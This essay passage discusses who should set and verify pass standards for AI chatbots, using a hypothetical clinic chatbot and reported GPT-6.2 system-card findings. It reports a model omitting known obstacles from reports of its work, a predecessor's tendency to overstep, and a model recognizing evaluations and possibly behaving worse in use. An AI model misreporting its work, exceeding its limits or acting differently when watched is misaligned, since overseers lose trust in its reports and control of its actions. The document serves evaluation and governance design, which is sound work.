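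OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, rules out one simple version (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating why.

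So OpenAI did not require GPT-6.2, at least, to match its predecessor on every alignment measure. The omitted obstacles also resemble one of the two problems that held GPT-6.1 back. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse at reporting its work, or its tendency to overstep may have been the deciding problem, and either could explain the different decisions. But an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

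OpenAI set the criterion, ran the tests and made the decision, though it does let outsiders check some things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model before these two, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users, along with evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organization Apollo Research. Such evaluators can confirm a test result, but they can't confirm that the model passed without a published pass mark. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is better evidence that it has a real standard than a successful launch would be.

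According to its card, GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when someone was evaluating it, so it could behave worse than Astra in use even if their test scores are similar.

### Who may set the bar

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that machines that reason about ethics are not full moral agents, so the developer or deployer must make sure that the machines' reasoning is ethical. For the clinic, this means that neither the vendor nor the manager can blame the chatbot. But this responsibility doesn't give them the sole right to decide how much risk patients should bear.

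The vendor knows most about how its chatbot fails, but it earns more if the standard is low. The clinic knows its patients but wants to save money on nurses. Patients bear the risk, though they may not know how often human nurses make mistakes. A regulator can stop clinics from lowering their standards to compete, but its rules will have to suit thousands of different uses.

The regulator could reasonably set a minimum standard for all clinics, which each clinic could raise with the help of its nurses and patients. The vendor could give evidence but not vote. Someone who neither built nor chose the chatbot should mark its replies, and somebody must have the authority to cancel the launch if it fails. All this has to be settled before the manager dismisses the night nurse and signs a three-year contract, or the standard won't protect patients.

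### What a pass statement should say

A statement that a chatbot has passed should let a reader work out what it passed and what could still go wrong. Suppose the clinic also ran 300 overdose trials on B, with no violations. It could publish this:

Chatbot B, version 2.3, met our criterion for answering adult patients' messages at night, provided that a nurse reads every reply within 15 minutes. A panel of nurses, patients and ethicists set the criterion in August, before the September test. It required the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval to be above 75% on each of four measures, and no reply that told an overdose patient to wait. Five hospital ethicists marked the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Out of 100 replies per measure, 84 passed for honesty, 85 for avoiding harm, 85 for respecting patients' choices and 86 for equal treatment. B never told the patient to wait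 in 300 separate overdose cases, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. This was B's first attempt. We did not test it with children or in languages other than English. Its 15 harmful replies are on our website. The pass ends after six months, or sooner if the chatbot or its use changes.

The vendor would prefer to advertise the system as "certified ethical", but the clinic could forbid that phrase in the contract and require any advertisement to mention at least the version, the use and the nurse.

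### When a pass lapses

The pass applies only to version 2.3 with the settings that the clinic tested. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a small change in version number doesn't guarantee that a pass still holds. If the model, its settings or the tools it can use change, the clinic should suspend the pass until it has tested the chatbot again. It needn't do so for a cosmetic change, such as a new colour for the chat window.

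The old evidence can also stop applying when the chatbot stays the same but is used differently. This happens if the nurse starts waiting until the next morning to read replies, or if the clinic lets teenagers sign up.

The clinic should retest the chatbot on new cases, because the vendor may have trained it on the old ones. The clinic should also repeat the cases that earlier versions failed, to check that old faults haven't returned, and report those results separately.

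The clinic should also count every attempt. A chatbot whose true pass rate on one measure is exactly 75% has about a 2% chance of getting the 84 passes it needs. If the vendor submits ten equally good versions, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 20%. The clinic could ask for more cases after each failure or limit the number of attempts per year.

If the new version fails, the clinic will want to keep using 2.3. Vendors often withdraw old versions, so the contract should specify how long 2.3 will remain available, and the clinic should know who will answer the messages if the vendor withdraws it.
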